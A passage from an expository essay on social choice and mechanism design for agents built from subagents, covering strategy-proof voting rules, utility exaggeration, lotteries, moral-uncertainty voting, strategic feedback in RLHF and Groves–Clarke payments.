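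The last rule gives the same budget as the ordinary median here, but it differs when the subagents are sharply divided. If two subagents want 10 and three want 0, the ordinary median is 0. Adding fixed points at 2, 4, 6 and 8 makes the budget 4, which is two fifths of the way up the line and the mean of the five reports. Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021), in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness*, show that evenly spaced points give the only strategy-proof rule that is proportional in this way. A designer can therefore keep some of the weight the mean gives to minorities without rewarding exaggeration.

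If the rule need not be efficient, the designer may use *n* + 1 fixed points. Six points at 6 would outnumber the five subagents, so the budget would be 6 whatever they reported.

If the rule may also treat subagents differently, it needs a number for every possible group of them, including the empty group, which makes 2ⁿ numbers. For each group, the rule takes the larger of the group's number and the highest ideal point in the group. It then chooses the smallest of these results, so a group with a low number can hold the budget down.

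Suppose finance wants a budget of 1, engineering wants 6 and sales wants 9. The rule assigns 4 to finance alone, 0 to any larger group that includes finance, and 10 to every other group. The resulting budget is 4. Finance can hold the budget to 4 by itself but needs another department's support to lower it further. If engineering wanted 3 instead of 6, the budget would be 3.

The more a designer knows about the subagents' preferences, the more rules can be strategy-proof. Massó and Moreno de Barreda (2011), in *On strategy-proofness and symmetric single-peakedness*, find that more rules qualify if preferences are also symmetric, so that only distance from the ideal point matters. Suppose a firm cannot spend between 4 and 6, and moves any median in that gap to the nearer of the two amounts. If the median subagent's ideal is 4.7, the firm spends 4, which that subagent prefers to 6 because 4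 is closer. Without symmetry, the subagent might prefer 6 and report 5.3 to get it.

In some decisions, each participant has a worst point instead of a best one. If a town must build a prison somewhere along a road, for example, each resident may want it as far from home as possible. Alcalde-Unzu and colleagues report that earlier researchers showed that a strategy-proof rule for such single-dipped preferences can have at most two possible outcomes. If each participant may have either single-peaked or single-dipped preferences, and the designer does not know which, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite impossibility applies again.

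Alcalde-Unzu and colleagues find more scope for strategy-proof rules if the designer knows which kind of preference each person has. A town choosing a site for a dog park might know that dog owners want it near some ideal spot and that certain other residents want to avoid it. Every strategy-proof rule can then work in two steps. First, the dog owners report their best points, which narrows the choice to one site or two neighbouring ones. If two remain, the other residents report their worst points, and the rule uses all the reports to choose between the two sites.

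### Majority rule on domains without cycles

Single-peaked preferences rule out Condorcet cycles because, of any three options on the line, nobody ranks the middle one last. In the cycle *x y z*, *y z x*, *z x y*, each option comes first once, second once and last once, so ruling out any one of those positions for any one option prevents the cycle. Preferences that aren't single-peaked can therefore also avoid cycles. For example, Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that voters in 2016 ranked Trump first or last of three candidates but never second.

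Each voter's preferences come from a limited set, called a domain, and the electorate is so large that exact ties have negligible probability. The voting rule must satisfy the Pareto condition, contraction independence, strategy-proofness and three further conditions. Strategy-proofness here covers lies by groups as well as individuals.

- **Anonymity.** All voters count equally.
- **Neutrality.** The rule treats all candidates alike.
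- **Decisiveness.** There is a single definite winner in all but a negligible share of cases.

They remark that they could have used Arrow's independence instead of the contraction form.

They prove that majority rule, which elects the Condorcet winner, satisfies all six conditions on a domain exactly when the domain contains no Condorcet cycle. To see why lying fails, suppose *x* is the Condorcet winner and every member of some group prefers *y*. The majority that prefers *x* to *y* includes nobody from the group, so it still ranks *x* above *y* whatever the group reports, and *y* cannot win.

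Campbell and Kelly (2003), in *A strategy-proofness characterization of majority rule*, call this argument the folk theorem. It requires a Condorcet winner both before and after the lie.

Dasgupta and Maskin also prove that no other rule satisfies the six conditions on any domain. With two candidates, suppose a rule elects *y* when 60% of voters prefer *x*. Since it treats voters and candidates equally, it must elect *x* when 60% prefer *y*. But if *y* supporters making up 20% of the electorate then pretended to prefer *x*, 60% of voters would report preferring *x*, so *y* would win and the liars would gain.

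With more than two candidates, suppose the rule elects *y* although a majority prefers *x* to *y*. By contraction independence, *y* would still win if all the other candidates dropped out, which is impossible by the argument for two candidates.

This uniqueness depends on strategy-proofness. Dasgupta and Maskin's earlier work required instead that only rankings count. Other rules could then satisfy the conditions on some domains, although majority rule satisfied them on more.

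The theorem is consistent with Moulin's, which allows many strategy-proof rules for single-peaked preferences, because most of Moulin's rules favour some options over others and neutrality excludes those. For example, if all four fixed points are at 0, one subagent can impose the lower of two budgets on the other four. Whether neutrality is a reasonable requirement depends on the decision. A firm may have good reason to favour its current budget, but an election that favoured one candidate would be hard to defend.

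The uniqueness proof above relies on a fifth of the electorate lying together, which would be hard to coordinate. Dasgupta and Maskin therefore show that the result still holds if only very small groups can lie together, for example groups of less than 1% of voters.

1. If a rule elected *y* when 50.4% preferred *x*, then, with the names swapped, it would elect *x* when 50.4% preferred *y*. A group of 0.8% could reverse that by switching sides, so the rule must follow the majority in contests this close.
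2. Now suppose it elected *y* when 50.9% preferred *x*. If 0.5% of voters, all supporters of *x*, pretended to prefer *y*, the reported majority for *x* would fall to 50.4%. By the first step *x* would then win, so the lie would pay.
3. Repeating the second step extends the result to majorities of any size.

They add that with a finite number of voters, it would be enough to rule out lies by individuals.

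### When a lie can create a cycle

These results assume that a liar can report only preferences from the domain. Dasgupta and Maskin think this is reasonable for some decisions, such as how much of a public good to provide. Each citizen names an amount, the government provides the median, and everyone pays an equal share of the cost. A citizen who can only name an amount cannot report preferences with two peaks. In a presidential election, by contrast, the organisers are unlikely to know in advance how voters' rankings are restricted, so voters can submit any ranking.

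A false ranking can then create a cycle where the true preferences contain none. In the earlier example with a default, the first subagent, whose true ranking was A B C, created one by ranking B, the Condorcet winner, last. Changing the default would not solve the general problem. Campbell and Kelly state that if a rule always names a single winner and elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, some individual can sometimes gain by lying even though the true preferences have a Condorcet winner.

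Dasgupta and Maskin instead choose at random from the Smith set, the smallest set of candidates each of whom beats every candidate outside it by a majority. If there is a Condorcet winner, the set contains only that candidate. If the reports form a cycle among three candidates, the set contains all three, and each wins with probability one third. They prove that this extended majority rule satisfies their conditions on every domain without Condorcet cycles, even if liars can report rankings from outside the domain.

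The proof assumes, in a footnote, that a voter will not lie if the lie creates any chance of a result worse than the honest one. This is a strong assumption about risk, and it means that the repair works for very cautious subagents but not for ordinary expected-utility maximisers. Suppose the first subagent in the example values A at 1, B at 0.2 and C at 0. Honesty gives it B, worth 0.2. The false cycle gives it each action with probability one third, worth 0.4 on average. A subagent that maximises expected value would therefore lie, and the same is true whenever it values B at less than half as much as A.

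Dasgupta and Maskin also cite evidence that real elections nearly always have a Condorcet winner, including a study of presidential elections at the American Psychological Association that found almost no cycles. This makes majority rule more practical than Condorcet's paradox might suggest. It is weaker evidence that majority rule resists lying, since the example had a Condorcet winner until the first subagent misreported. But that subagent was one of only three, and a single voter in a national election could rarely create a cycle.

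### Whether strategy-proofness still goes with Arrow's independence

The one-to-one correspondence between strategy-proof choice rules and ranking rules that satisfy Arrow's conditions relies on moving any two actions to the top of every report, which restricted preferences may not allow. For example, nobody with single-peaked preferences ranks budgets of 0 and 10 as the two best when a budget between them is available.

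One direction of the connection between independence and strategy-proofness still holds when preferences are restricted. Vickrey's argument compares only an honest profile with a false one, so it applies whenever both belong to the restricted domain. If a ranking rule is independent and non-perverse on that domain, then choosing its top action is strategy-proof there. Pairwise majority is such a rule when preferences are single-peaked and the number of subagents is odd.

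Kalai and Muller (1977), in *Characterization of Domains Admitting Nondictatorial Social Welfare Functions and Nonmanipulable Voting Procedures*, showed that a domain of preferences allows a non-dictatorial ranking rule satisfying Arrow's conditions exactly when it allows a non-dictatorial, strategy-proof choice rule. A restriction on preferences that avoids one impossibility therefore also avoids the other. This result concerns only whether such rules exist, whereas Satterthwaite's correspondence pairs each strategy-proof rule with a ranking rule that satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives.

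A rule without a dictator can still depend on the reports of only a few subagents, for example two. Blair and Muller, in *Essential aggregation procedures on restricted domains of preferences*, therefore require every voter to have some power. They characterise the domains that allow such rules, again for both Arrow's conditions and strategy-proofness, and derive Kalai and Muller's result as a corollary.

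The equivalence needs care when there are infinitely many options, as when a budget can be any amount between 0 and 10. Busetto and Codognato (2009) give an example with infinitely many options in which Kalai and Muller's theorem about strategy-proof rules fails. They also offer two ways around the problem, one of which is to consider a narrower class of choice rules.

### Choosing by lottery

If subagents may hold any preferences and the composite agent needs more than two possible outcomes, it can still use chance to pick an action. The rule then uses the subagents' reported rankings to assign each action a probability. Subagents care about expected value, so the rule is strategy-proof if none can raise its expected value by misreporting its ranking, whatever values underlie its true ranking.

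Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, proved that every strategy-proof lottery rule is a probability mixture of unilateral and duple rules, meaning that it works as if it drew one of these rules at random and then applied it. A unilateral rule depends on only one subagent's report, and a duple rule only ever chooses between two fixed actions.

The firm could, for example, draw two of its three projects at random and hold a majority vote between them. Repair beats both other projects, and saving beats the launch, so repair would have a two-thirds chance and saving one third. No department could gain by lying, since each vote would be between two options. But if the firm had ten projects and every department ranked the same one first, that project would be in the drawn pair only one time in five. The rest of the time, the firm would carry out a project that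 all three departments liked less.

The Pareto condition excludes lotteries like this one. *Stronger Impossibility Results for Strategy-Proof Voting with i.i.d. Beliefs* (Leung, Lui and Pass, 2018) explains that, by Gibbard's theorem, a strategy-proof rule satisfying the Pareto condition must pick one subagent at random and carry out its favourite. If the rule also treats subagents equally, each must have the same chance of being picked. This rule is called random ballot or random dictatorship.

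Random ballot is strategy-proof because a subagent's ballot affects the outcome only if the rule draws it. The subagent then gets whatever it named, so it does best to name its favourite.

Subagents rarely know exactly what the others will report, but a theorem by Andrew McLennan, described by Leung and colleagues, shows that taking this uncertainty into account helps little. McLennan supposes that each voter thinks the others' rankings are independent draws from a single distribution. If a rule must make honesty optimal for every such distribution, treat voters equally and satisfy the Pareto condition, then random ballot is still the only possibility when there are at least three candidates.

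Leung and colleagues then relax the Pareto condition. They require only that each candidate win with probability at least 1 − *ε* in at least one profile where every voter ranks that candidate first. Even so, each candidate's chance of winning differs from its chance under random ballot by at most a constant multiple of *ε*, where the constant depends on the number of candidates.

Another approach is to limit how strongly voters may feel about the options. Lederer, in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, takes Gibbard's theorem to mean that strategy-proof lotteries are either indecisive or unfair. He asks what becomes possible if honesty has to be optimal only for voters whose utilities fall in a specified set. Like single-peakedness, this helps only if the designer knows something about the subagents in advance.

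### The cost of random ballot

Suppose two subagents choose among A, B and a compromise, C. One values A at 1 and B at 0, and the other values B at 1 and A at 0. Both value C at 0.9. Random ballot chooses A or B with equal probability and never chooses C, so each subagent's expected value is 0.5. Both would prefer a guarantee of C.

This does not violate the Pareto condition, because whichever action the rule chooses is one subagent's favourite. The lottery is still inefficient, because before the draw both subagents would prefer C to the lottery. The rule cannot replace the lottery with C, because the same rankings could come from subagents who value C at 0.1 and would be better off with the lottery.

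Drawing a random pair would do somewhat better in this example. If a coin toss settled ties, each action would win with probability one third, and each subagent would expect about 0.63. But if both subagents ranked A first, the rule would fail to choose A one time in three, when it drew B and C.

The bargaining in Newberry and Ord's moral parliament is meant to recover such compromises. Newberry and Ord call the lottery that the delegates expect "proportional chances voting". It is mathematically the same as drawing one ballot at random, but they avoid the name "random dictator" because a delegate may vote for a compromise negotiated with others.

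They use proportional chances mainly so that small groups keep some influence. A group with 51% of the delegates can ignore everyone else under plurality, but under proportional chances it has a reason to bargain even with a small minority, because every vote changes the odds. In Kira's parliament, the pork pie would have a 40% chance if the delegates who care only about human welfare all voted for it. Each vote the other delegates persuaded them to move to the lentil curry would reduce that chance by one percentage point.

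However, because the option with the most votes actually wins, the parliament can produce Condorcet cycles. Newberry and Ord give an example in which three theories each have a third of the delegates, and the parliament chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. No choice from all three options could then satisfy contraction independence. They consider this a major theoretical defect, although they think some such inconsistency is nearly unavoidable in any method that prevents a theory from dominating merely by claiming that the stakes are enormous.

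Bargaining also changes the incentives that made random ballot strategy-proof. Suppose the two subagents agree to vote for C.

| | Other votes for C | Other votes for its favourite |
|---|---|---|
| **Subagent votes for C** | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| **Subagent votes for its favourite** | 0.95 | 0.5 |

Each number is the subagent's expected payoff. In both columns, the subagent does better by voting for its own favourite, so each subagent has a reason to break the agreement, and if both do, they are back at 0.5. Honest voting is therefore a dominant strategy, which keeps the votes honest but also prevents the compromise unless something makes the agreement binding.

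Binding agreements create another problem, because subagents can gain by opening with extreme positions. Suppose there is a fourth action, D, which the second subagent values at 0.8 and the first at −2. The second subagent prefers B but threatens to vote for D unless the first makes concessions. If the first subagent believes the threat, it expects −0.5 from voting for A without a deal, since A and D would each win half the time. It would then rather agree to B for certain, which it values at 0. Without the threat, it would have expected 0.5 from voting for A and had no reason to accept B.

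The second subagent has therefore gained by claiming a false favourite, which would never have helped it under random ballot without bargaining. It would also have lost little by carrying out its threat, since it values D almost as much as B.

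## Exaggeration when reported utilities are added

Random ballot never chose the compromise C, although both subagents valued it at 0.9. Under another rule, each subagent reports a utility for every action, and the composite agent takes the action with the highest sum. This rule would choose C, because C totals 1.8 while A and B total 1 each.

John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if the subagents and the composite agent all maximise expected utility, and the composite agent agrees with its subagents whenever they are unanimous, its utility must be a weighted sum of theirs. A designer who wants those properties must therefore add the subagents' utilities, but can choose the weights.

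The theorem assumes the utilities are known. If the composite agent has to ask for them, its subagents can lie about how much they care.

### A bigger gap in the same direction

Adding reported utilities, like the earlier rule that added grades, satisfies a version of independence for utilities, because the utilities reported for a third action do not affect the comparison of *x* with *y*. It also satisfies contraction independence, because removing a losing action leaves the other totals unchanged.

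When reported utilities are added, a subagent can affect the total by exaggerating the gap between *x* and *y* while keeping their order, so Vickrey's argument does not rule out misreporting.

Poole and Mackworth's textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* gives an example in which three people choose a day for a meeting. Their true utilities are as follows.

| | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday |
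|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| Bob | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Cory | 11 | 7 | 6 |
| **Total** | 14 | 19 | 16 |

Tuesday wins if everyone is honest. If Alice reports 2 for Tuesday instead of 8, Tuesday's total falls to 13 and her favourite, Wednesday, wins with 16. Any number below 5 for Tuesday would have worked, as would any number above 13 for Wednesday. Alice's reported ranking is the same in every case, so none of these lies could affect a rule that used only rankings. Her lie lowers the group's true total from 19 to 16.

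Cory can also lie by reporting 0 for both Tuesday and Wednesday. This cuts their totals to 12 and 10, so Cory's favourite, Monday, wins with 14. If Alice and Cory both lie, Monday still wins, and Alice gets the day she likes least. She could respond by reporting 100 for Wednesday, and Cory could then report 1,000 for Monday. Payments can make such claims costly. Without payments, the designer at least has to limit the reporting scale.

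In some settings, independence even guarantees that lies can pay. Elkind, Greger and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Score*, study groups that divide a budget among several uses, where each member proposes a division and wants the result to be as close to it as possible. They consider three conditions:

- The rule treats all members equally.
- If all members propose the same share for some use, that use gets that share.
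- Each use's share depends only on the shares that members propose for it, which is a form of independence.

With at least three uses, averaging the proposals is the only rule that meets all three conditions. But a subagent can gain by exaggerating when proposals are averaged, as with the mean budget earlier, so no strategy-proof rule meets all three.

*Settling the Score* also covers a strategy-proof rule that adds utilities. It measures each member's loss by the distance between the result and that member's proposal, and picks the division with the smallest total loss. When there are only two uses, this is the median proposal. Alice could exploit the meeting rule, by contrast, because it let her choose the size of her own gaps.

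### Extreme reports on a limited scale

Suppose each reported utility must be between 0 and 10. A subagent never does worse by raising the number for its favourite action or lowering the number for its least favourite. It can therefore safely report 10 for its favourite and 0 for its least favourite, whatever their true values.

It is harder for a subagent to choose what to report for the actions between its favorite and its least favorite. If it knows all the other reports, it can always do as well as possible with an extreme report, because if any report would make *x* win, so would 10 for *x* and 0 for everything else. But a subagent that is uncertain about the other reports may do better with a number in the middle. Suppose it ranks A above B above C and reports 10 for A and 0 for C. The others' totals will be one of two lists.

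| Totals from the others | 0 for B | 8 for B | 10 for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 0, B 5, C 12 | C wins | B wins | B wins |
| A 5, B 6, C 0 | A wins | A wins | B wins |

Reporting 8 for B is the subagent's best choice in both cases. That would be true whether it valued B at 2 or at 9, so the report is very weak evidence of how much it likes B.

Such fine-tuning rarely matters in a large group. One subagent's points change the result only if two actions are nearly tied, and each extra point for B is then about as likely as the previous one to do so. The subagent should therefore give B all 10 points if an extra point helps on balance, and 0 if it hurts. Every action ends up with either 10 or 0, which turns the sum into approval voting.

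Suppose the meeting rule used a scale from 0 to 11 and everyone reported only 0 or 11. If all three people gave 11 only to their favourite day, the three days would tie. If they also gave 11 to their second choice, Tuesday would win with 33 points. In both cases, the reports would not show that the choice of day matters much more to Alice than to Bob.

Poole and Mackworth also consider a simpler scheduler that asks people when they are available and picks the time that suits the most people. This is approval voting, and people can force a time they prefer by claiming to be busy at others. It may be unclear whether they are lying, because people differ in which plans they would be willing to move.

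Exaggeration can make every subagent worse off. Suppose three subagents face three decisions, each between two actions. In each decision, a different subagent gains 9 from one action, and the other two gain 1 each from the other. If all are honest, each subagent wins the decision it cares about most and gains 9 overall. But a subagent can win an extra decision by claiming 10 where its true gain is 1, because the reported gains for its preferred action then total 11, against 9 for the other. If all three claim 10 in every decision, the majority always wins and each subagent gains only 2 overall.

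Kikuchi and Koriyama (2023), in *A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility*, describe a similar problem from their earlier work. Several groups, such as states or parties, decide between two alternatives, and each group can split its voting weight between the alternatives to reflect its members' views. Each group does best by putting all its weight on one alternative, but some other arrangement would be better for all of them.

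### Why a better formula does not help

Dasgupta and Maskin proved that strategy-proof rules with a clear winner use only rankings, so a designer cannot make such a rule strategy-proof by finding a better way to combine the numbers. The theorem holds even if the subagents' preferences are restricted, for example to single-peaked ones. The proof starts by supposing that two profiles with the same rankings but different numbers produce different winners.

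1. Turn the first profile into the second by replacing the numbers of one group at a time, where everybody in a group has the same ranking. At some step the winner must change, say from *x* to *y*.
2. The group whose numbers changed ranks *x* and *y* in the same order before and after. If it prefers *y*, then members whose true utilities are the old numbers gain by reporting the new ones.
3. If it prefers *x*, then members whose true utilities are the new numbers gain by reporting the old ones. In either case, the rule is not strategy-proof.

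Dasgupta and Maskin assume a continuum of voters, no indifference between candidates, and a rule that sorts utility functions into finitely many classes, as a ten-point scale does. They let groups of voters lie together, but arbitrarily small groups are enough for the proof. If a composite agent has finitely many subagents and always chooses a single action, the same steps work with one subagent lying at a time.

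They take the theorem as support for Arrow's view of utilities. Arrow argued that offering someone a choice between two options can show which one they prefer, but that there is no reliable way to find out how strongly they prefer it.

Lotteries show why the theorem needs a single winner. Suppose the composite agent draws one subagent at random and lets it choose between C for certain and a coin toss between A and B. The subagent has no reason to lie. Suppose it ranks A first, C second and B last. On a scale where B is 0 and A is 1, it will take C if it values C at 0.9, and the coin toss if it values C at 0.1. The result therefore depends on more than its ranking. Unlike the sum, however, this rule weighs a subagent's preferences only against one another, not against other subagents' preferences.

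### A weaker standard of honesty

The sum might still work if honesty only had to be an equilibrium, given each subagent's beliefs about the others. Kikuchi and Koriyama show that it does not, under these assumptions:

- There are at least two subagents and at least two actions.
- Each subagent's payoff from each action is a number between 0 and 1, which only that subagent knows.
- The payoffs are random, with a joint density and full support. Roughly, any combination could occur, but no exact combination has a positive probability. The payoffs of different subagents may be correlated.
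- Subagents cannot pay one another.

A rule for combining the subagents' reports may use a lottery. It is ex ante Pareto efficient if, before the subagents learn their payoffs, no other rule would raise one subagent's expected payoff without lowering another's. Kikuchi and Koriyama prove that only a dictatorial rule can both be efficient in this sense and make honesty an equilibrium.

The efficient rules are exactly those that maximise a weighted sum of payoffs. Unless one subagent has all the weight, some subagent has a positive weight of at most one half. Suppose that subagent's true payoffs run from 0.3 to 0.8. Reporting 0 for its worst action and 1 for its best never hurts it. If the others are honest, this exaggeration also strictly raises its expected payoff, because there is always some chance that their reports leave the result close enough for the exaggeration to change it.

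This theorem applies even when there are only two actions, where the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not. Majority voting between two actions is strategy-proof, but it ignores how strongly each subagent prefers one action to the other. In the three decisions above, majority voting gave each subagent a utility of 2, while adding honestly reported utilities gave each 9.

Linking many decisions can partly prevent exaggeration. Kikuchi and Koriyama cite a 2007 result by Jackson and Sonnenschein, who showed that a mechanism covering many independent copies of a decision can come close to any efficient rule. Each subagent may report a strong preference only as often as expected from the known odds. In the three decisions, each subagent could report 9 only once. If the others were honest, it would do best to use that report on the decision it really cared about.

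### Rescaling the reports

Another common fix is to rescale each subagent's numbers so that its favourite action gets 1 and its worst gets 0. A subagent then gains nothing by multiplying all its numbers by 100. With two actions, adding the rescaled numbers is equivalent to majority voting, which is strategy-proof, but with three or more, the ranking of two actions can depend on the numbers reported for a third.

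| Subagents | *x* | *y* | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| One | 5 | 10 | 0 |

If the rule adds these numbers without rescaling them, *y* beats *x* by 26 to 25, whether or not *z* is on the list. Rescaling divides every number by 10 when *z* is listed, so *y* wins by 2.6 to 2.5. If *z* is removed, whichever of *x* and *y* a subagent likes less becomes its worst action and drops to 0. The first two subagents then give 1 to *x* and 0 to *y*, the third does the reverse, and *x* wins by 2 to 1. All three rank *z* last, but listing it changes the winner from *x* to *y*, which the third subagent prefers, so that subagent has a reason to propose *z*.

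Rescaling also lets a subagent affect whether *x* or *y* wins by lying about *z*. Suppose one of the first two subagents reports 6 for *z* and tells the truth about *x* and *y*. Its reports of 10, 8 and 6 become 1, 0.5 and 0, which lowers *y*'s total to 2.3, so *x* wins with 2.5. Under the plain sum, the same lie would have changed only *z*'s total.

Even if every subagent's true best and worst values are 1 and 0, a subagent can still lie about how much it values the actions in between. Kikuchi and Koriyama cite Börgers and Postl, who studied two agents with opposite rankings of three options, where only the value of the middle option is private. In that setting too, honesty is an equilibrium under a weighted sum only if one agent has all the weight.

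### Agents that add learned values

*Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) describes an agent made of subagents that each learn by trial and error to predict their own reward. For every available action, each subagent sends a central arbitrator a Q-value, its estimate of the total reward it will receive from then on if the agent takes that action. The arbitrator picks the action with the highest sum of Q-values.

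These subagents have no incentive to misreport because they do not choose their reports. The learning process fits their Q-values to the rewards that follow and does not select them for their effect on the arbitrator.

The arbitrator can receive inflated numbers even when no subagent is trying to mislead it. This happens when the subagents use a learning algorithm called Q-learning, because each one assumes that the agent's next actions will be the best ones for that subagent. Its estimates of future reward are then too optimistic, and the agent as a whole performs worse. If the subagents instead use an algorithm called Sarsa, each one estimates its future reward given what the whole agent will do next. Russell and Zimdars show that adding these estimates leads to the best overall behaviour.

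### Moral theories with voting budgets

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) build agents whose subagents are moral theories, as in Newberry and Ord's parliament. Each theory scores the available actions, and the agent has some credence in each theory. Adding the scores, weighted by credence, would give undue influence to a theory whose numbers were larger only because it used smaller units. Ecoffet and Lehman doubt that utilitarianism, which here counts harms, shares any common unit with deontology, which judges actions by rules.

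Ecoffet and Lehman test two alternatives in simple simulated worlds based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the agent intervenes. In the first, Nash voting, each theory gets the same budget of votes to spend for or against actions over an episode, and the agent takes the action with the highest total, weighted by credence. They train each theory's voting policy to maximise that theory's own score, so this system rewards tactical voting.

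In one of their tests, the agent can push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it into two people, or do nothing. If five people are on the main track, the theories score these actions as follows.

| | Push | Divert | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −5 |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Diverting the trolley is a reasonable compromise and would have the highest plain sum of utilities, but Nash voting never chose it, apart from minor artefacts. The theory with more credence always got its preferred action, because even a slight preference was enough reason for a theory to spend its whole voting budget. The agent sometimes compromised when Ecoffet and Lehman trained the voting policies without revealing which theory each policy was competing against.

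In a simpler test with a single decision, the number of people at risk made no difference to the result. It mattered when each episode had two decisions and the stakes of the second were unknown during the first, because a theory then had a reason to save votes. Ecoffet and Lehman leave open whether a theory could gain by steering the agent into situations that force rival theories to use up their budgets.

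Their other method, variance voting, removes the opportunity to misreport by computing each theory's votes directly from its Q-values, divided by their typical spread. The agent chooses the compromise when its credences in the two theories are similar. But dividing by the spread is another form of rescaling, and it fails in the same way.

Ecoffet and Lehman show this by adding a "doomsday" action that is never the best option under either theory. Suppose an agent must make a single decision, either to divert a trolley into one person or to let it hit five. These options score −1 and −5 under utilitarianism, and −1 and 0 under deontology. Rescaling makes the two gaps equal, so the agent diverts the trolley if its credence in utilitarianism is above 50%. Doomsday scores −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology, so once it is added, rescaling shrinks the gap between the original options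 far more for utilitarianism than for deontology. The credence needed to divert the trolley rises to about 89%. In Ecoffet and Lehman's experiments, adding doomsday also often changed the decision from diverting to doing nothing.

Doomsday did not affect Nash voting. Ecoffet and Lehman conjecture, without proof, that Nash voting satisfies independence but violates the Pareto condition. They could compute variance voting's votes directly because they had specified the theories' preferences.

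### Feedback from people

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and the developers fit a reward model to these comparisons, then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats the people who give feedback as strategic once they understand how the system combines their answers.

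Siththaranjan and colleagues found that fitting one reward model to everyone's comparisons amounts to the Borda count. People can therefore gain by ranking a strong rival to their favorite lower than they actually prefer it. Other methods estimate a separate reward function for each person and add them up, which makes exaggeration possible.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two people and two features of an answer, which we call brevity and warmth.

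| | Brevity | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Answer B | 0.75 | 0 |

One person values only brevity, and the other values only warmth. If both report honestly, option A wins with a total reported utility of 1 to option B's 0.75. If the first person pretends to dislike warmth as much as the second likes it, their reports on warmth cancel out. B then wins by 0.75 to 0.5, and the first person gets a utility of 0.75 instead of 0.5.

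Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, one strategic person can make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad by overstating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about. But with *k* people, a strategy-proof method can guarantee at most 1/*k* of the best achievable total utility. Their proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.

They propose a compromise that estimates how much weight each person puts on each feature and takes the median weight for each feature, with an allowance for estimation error. The most anyone can gain by lying shrinks as people answer more questions. The proof assumes the model can vary each feature independently. Under that assumption, and if the estimates are accurate, training pushes a feature up when its median weight is positive and down when it is negative. In effect, people take a majority vote on each feature, so exaggerating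 a weight does not add votes. The assumption fails in the example above, where the only way to get more brevity is to give up warmth.

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies groups, such as a company's departments, that share one language model. Each group reports a reward for every possible answer, and the provider trains the model to maximise the sum of these rewards minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The rewards cannot be negative, and each group's rewards must either add up to 1 or have a maximum of 1.

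These limits do not prevent exaggeration. Suppose a group gives every answer a positive reward but likes some answers more than others. Sun and colleagues prove that the group can always gain by understating the reward of its least-liked answer. If its rewards must add up to 1, it can gain by also overstating the reward of its favourite. The lie makes the model less likely to produce the least-liked answer.

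To move the meeting, Alice had to lower her score for Tuesday by more than 3 points, and she needed to know roughly what Bob and Cory would report. Here, the model gives every answer some probability, and the lie helps a group no matter what the others report. A group whose lowest reward is 0 can't use this lie, but Sun and colleagues give a condition under which another lie helps, and argue that this condition is very likely to hold. They conclude that a provider who wants honest reports while maximising the sum has to charge the groups for their influence.

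## Payments that make truthful reporting a dominant strategy

Alice moved the meeting to Wednesday by understating her value for Tuesday, and she paid nothing for doing so. If people had to pay the value they reported for the chosen day, she would have another reason to lie. Reporting truthfully would mean paying 8 for a Tuesday worth 8 to her, so she would do better to report a lower number that still got Tuesday chosen. To remove both incentives, the rule must let her report change what she pays only when it changes which day is chosen.

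In *Incentives in Teams*, Groves (1973) studied this problem in a conglomerate, which is much like a composite agent. Its head coordinates semi-autonomous subunits and has to set their managers' pay so that the managers pass on accurate information.

### The Groves payment

Suppose a subagent's true value for action *a* is *v*(*a*), measured in money, and it reports *r*(*a*). Let *O*(*a*) be the total value that the other subagents report for *a*. The aggregator chooses the action with the highest *r*(*a*) + *O*(*a*), then gives the subagent this transfer:

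*O*(*a*) − *h*

The amount *h* may depend on the others' reports but not on the subagent's own. If the transfer is negative, the subagent pays. With these transfers, truthful reporting is a dominant strategy.

1. The subagent ends up with *v*(*a*) + *O*(*a*) − *h*.
2. Its report cannot change *h* or what the others report, so it wants the action with the highest *v*(*a*) + *O*(*a*).
3. If it reports honestly, *r* equals *v*, and this is exactly the action the aggregator chooses.

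The transfer makes the subagent's total equal, up to a constant, to the sum that the aggregator already maximises. The proof holds even if the other subagents lie, because their lies only change the numbers in *O*, and honesty is the best response to any *O*.

This is consistent with the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which applies when subagents can have any preferences over the possible outcomes. Here an outcome includes a payment as well as an action, and the proof assumes that subagents have quasilinear preferences, meaning that each values money linearly. Paying 3 always lowers a subagent's utility by 3, whatever the decision and however much money it already has. In *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, Nisan describes money as a yardstick for how much someone prefers one option to another, and says that its existence is an assumption, though a fairly reasonable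 one in many circumstances.

If the aggregator must always choose the action with the highest true total, only payments of this form make truthful reporting a dominant strategy, so the designer can choose only *h*. *Mechanism Design* credits this result to Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont for unrestricted values, and to Bengt Holmström for any smoothly connected set of possible values.

### Pivotal payments for the meeting

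With *h* set to zero, the aggregator would have to pay Alice 11, Bob 15 and Cory 12 for a Tuesday meeting worth 19 to the three together. In 1971, Edward Clarke proposed a cheaper choice, setting *h* to the highest total the others could have had if the subagent had not taken part. Each subagent then pays the amount by which its participation lowers the others' total. *Incentive-based Decentralization* gives this as the guiding principle of such schemes. A subagent pays nothing unless it is pivotal, meaning its report changes the decision.

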